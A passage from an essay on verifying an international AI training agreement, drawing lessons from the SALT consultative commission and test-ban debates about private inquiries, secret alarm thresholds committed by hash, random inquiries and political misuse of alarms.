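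Either government could ask the commission about an ambiguous activity, and the other could voluntarily supply information to explain it. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and expert advisers. The commission's proceedings were private, and neither side could publish them without the other's consent. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, said this rule made the discussions candid and problems easier to solve. He acknowledged that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. As a compromise, the US government informed selected committees of Congress about any understandings the commission reached.

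Buchheim had an obvious interest in defending the commission, and the secrecy made such claims hard for outsiders to check. The procedure still had a clear advantage over a public protest. Analysts studied questionable findings from US intelligence before the commissioners raised them, and the Soviet side could explain them without appearing to give in to an accusation.

The commission depended on both governments wanting to settle their disputes. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes how the Reagan administration downplayed the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The commission also failed to resolve some well-founded complaints. The United States objected to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the treaty on missile defenses. Unresolved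 disputes had contributed to the administration's decision in 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons.

Private consultation can therefore keep a false alarm from becoming an accusation, but it can't force a guilty state to confess, and it gives a violator a chance to stall. The commission had completed only 15 sessions by September 1979, a little over six years after it adopted its rules. A training run could finish before the commissioners of a similar body for AI met, so that body would need staff who were always available and a deadline after which either side could move to inspection.

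### Who controls the threshold

Governments should choose how many false inquiries they will accept, because that choice determines how much intrusion their operators face. They are poorly placed to choose the score that triggers an alarm, because it depends on the equipment and legitimate work at each site and has to change when either does. Technical staff could adjust the score to keep the false-alarm rate at the agreed level, and report any loss of sensitivity to both sides.

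The decision to accuse is political. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reports that during SALT, a government working group made recommendations about suspicious Soviet activity, but the president decided whether to raise it. This let analysts report a concern without committing the country to a dispute. Such an arrangement works best if analysts also report how uncertain they are.

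With a one-bit verdict, an assessor who is 60% sure of a violation might send the same bit as one who is 99% sure, so the governments could not apply their own standards of proof. Whoever wrote the assessor's instructions would in effect set the threshold for an accusation. The parties could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on the required level of certainty, or by allowing a few more bits to express how sure the assessor is.

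These choices will remain partly political even with better measurement. Dong's article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, lists the placement of red lines among the political questions that verification can't eliminate. The two sides may also disagree about who should have the final say. If both must approve an accusation, the accused state can veto it, but if either can act alone, a side that disagrees with the joint secretariat can simply bypass it. One possible compromise is to require joint approval for penalties but let the secretariat open an inquiry on its own.

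Publishing the threshold would show operators that the verifier applies the same rule to everyone. It would also help a violator, who could privately test ways to disguise a training run until it scored just below the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder, but it lets the verifier lower the threshold for a country it dislikes or raise it to avoid an awkward dispute.

Harack and colleagues face a similar problem with tests of AI models. They would make the testing infrastructure as open as possible but keep some test questions secret, so that developers can't prepare for them. A verifier could likewise publish its procedures and measured error rates while keeping the exact cutoff secret. In advance, it could give both sides a hash of the cutoff combined with a long random number, so that nobody could guess the cutoff by trial and error. Revealing both later would prove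 that the verifier had not changed the cutoff after seeing the data.

Keeping the cutoff secret would gradually become less effective, because an operator could run small permitted jobs and see which ones led to an inquiry. The verifier would need to change the cutoff from time to time and open some inquiries at random, so that an operator couldn't tell what had prompted any particular inquiry. The random inquiries would add to the burden on honest sites.

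### Alarms as political tools

Opponents of an agreement can exploit uncertainty even when the monitoring works as designed. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that the technique was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban.

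Daley expects the same to happen with AI. Fear of espionage will limit what the verifier may see, and critics will use the resulting doubts to demand more access. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes that independent teams test the claims and that a panel with security clearances publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges without revealing how to evade detection. This would work only if both governments trusted the panel.

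A government could also use inquiries to spy, by requesting them at sites it wants to learn about. The stages protect innocent operators' secrets much less well than they protect the operators from accusation. In the three-stage example, five such requests in one review would add only 0.005 expected false accusations, because the later stages would clear nearly all the sites. But the requests would also subject five more honest operators to questioning and lead to 0.5 more on-site inspections on average.

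Requiring a recorded alarm before any inquiry would limit this abuse, but it would also prevent a government from acting on a genuine tip from a spy or whistleblower. The parties could allow a few requests without an alarm and have the inspectors in those cases report their findings only to the joint secretariat. The requesting state would then learn whether the site was compliant, but not what else the inspectors had seen.
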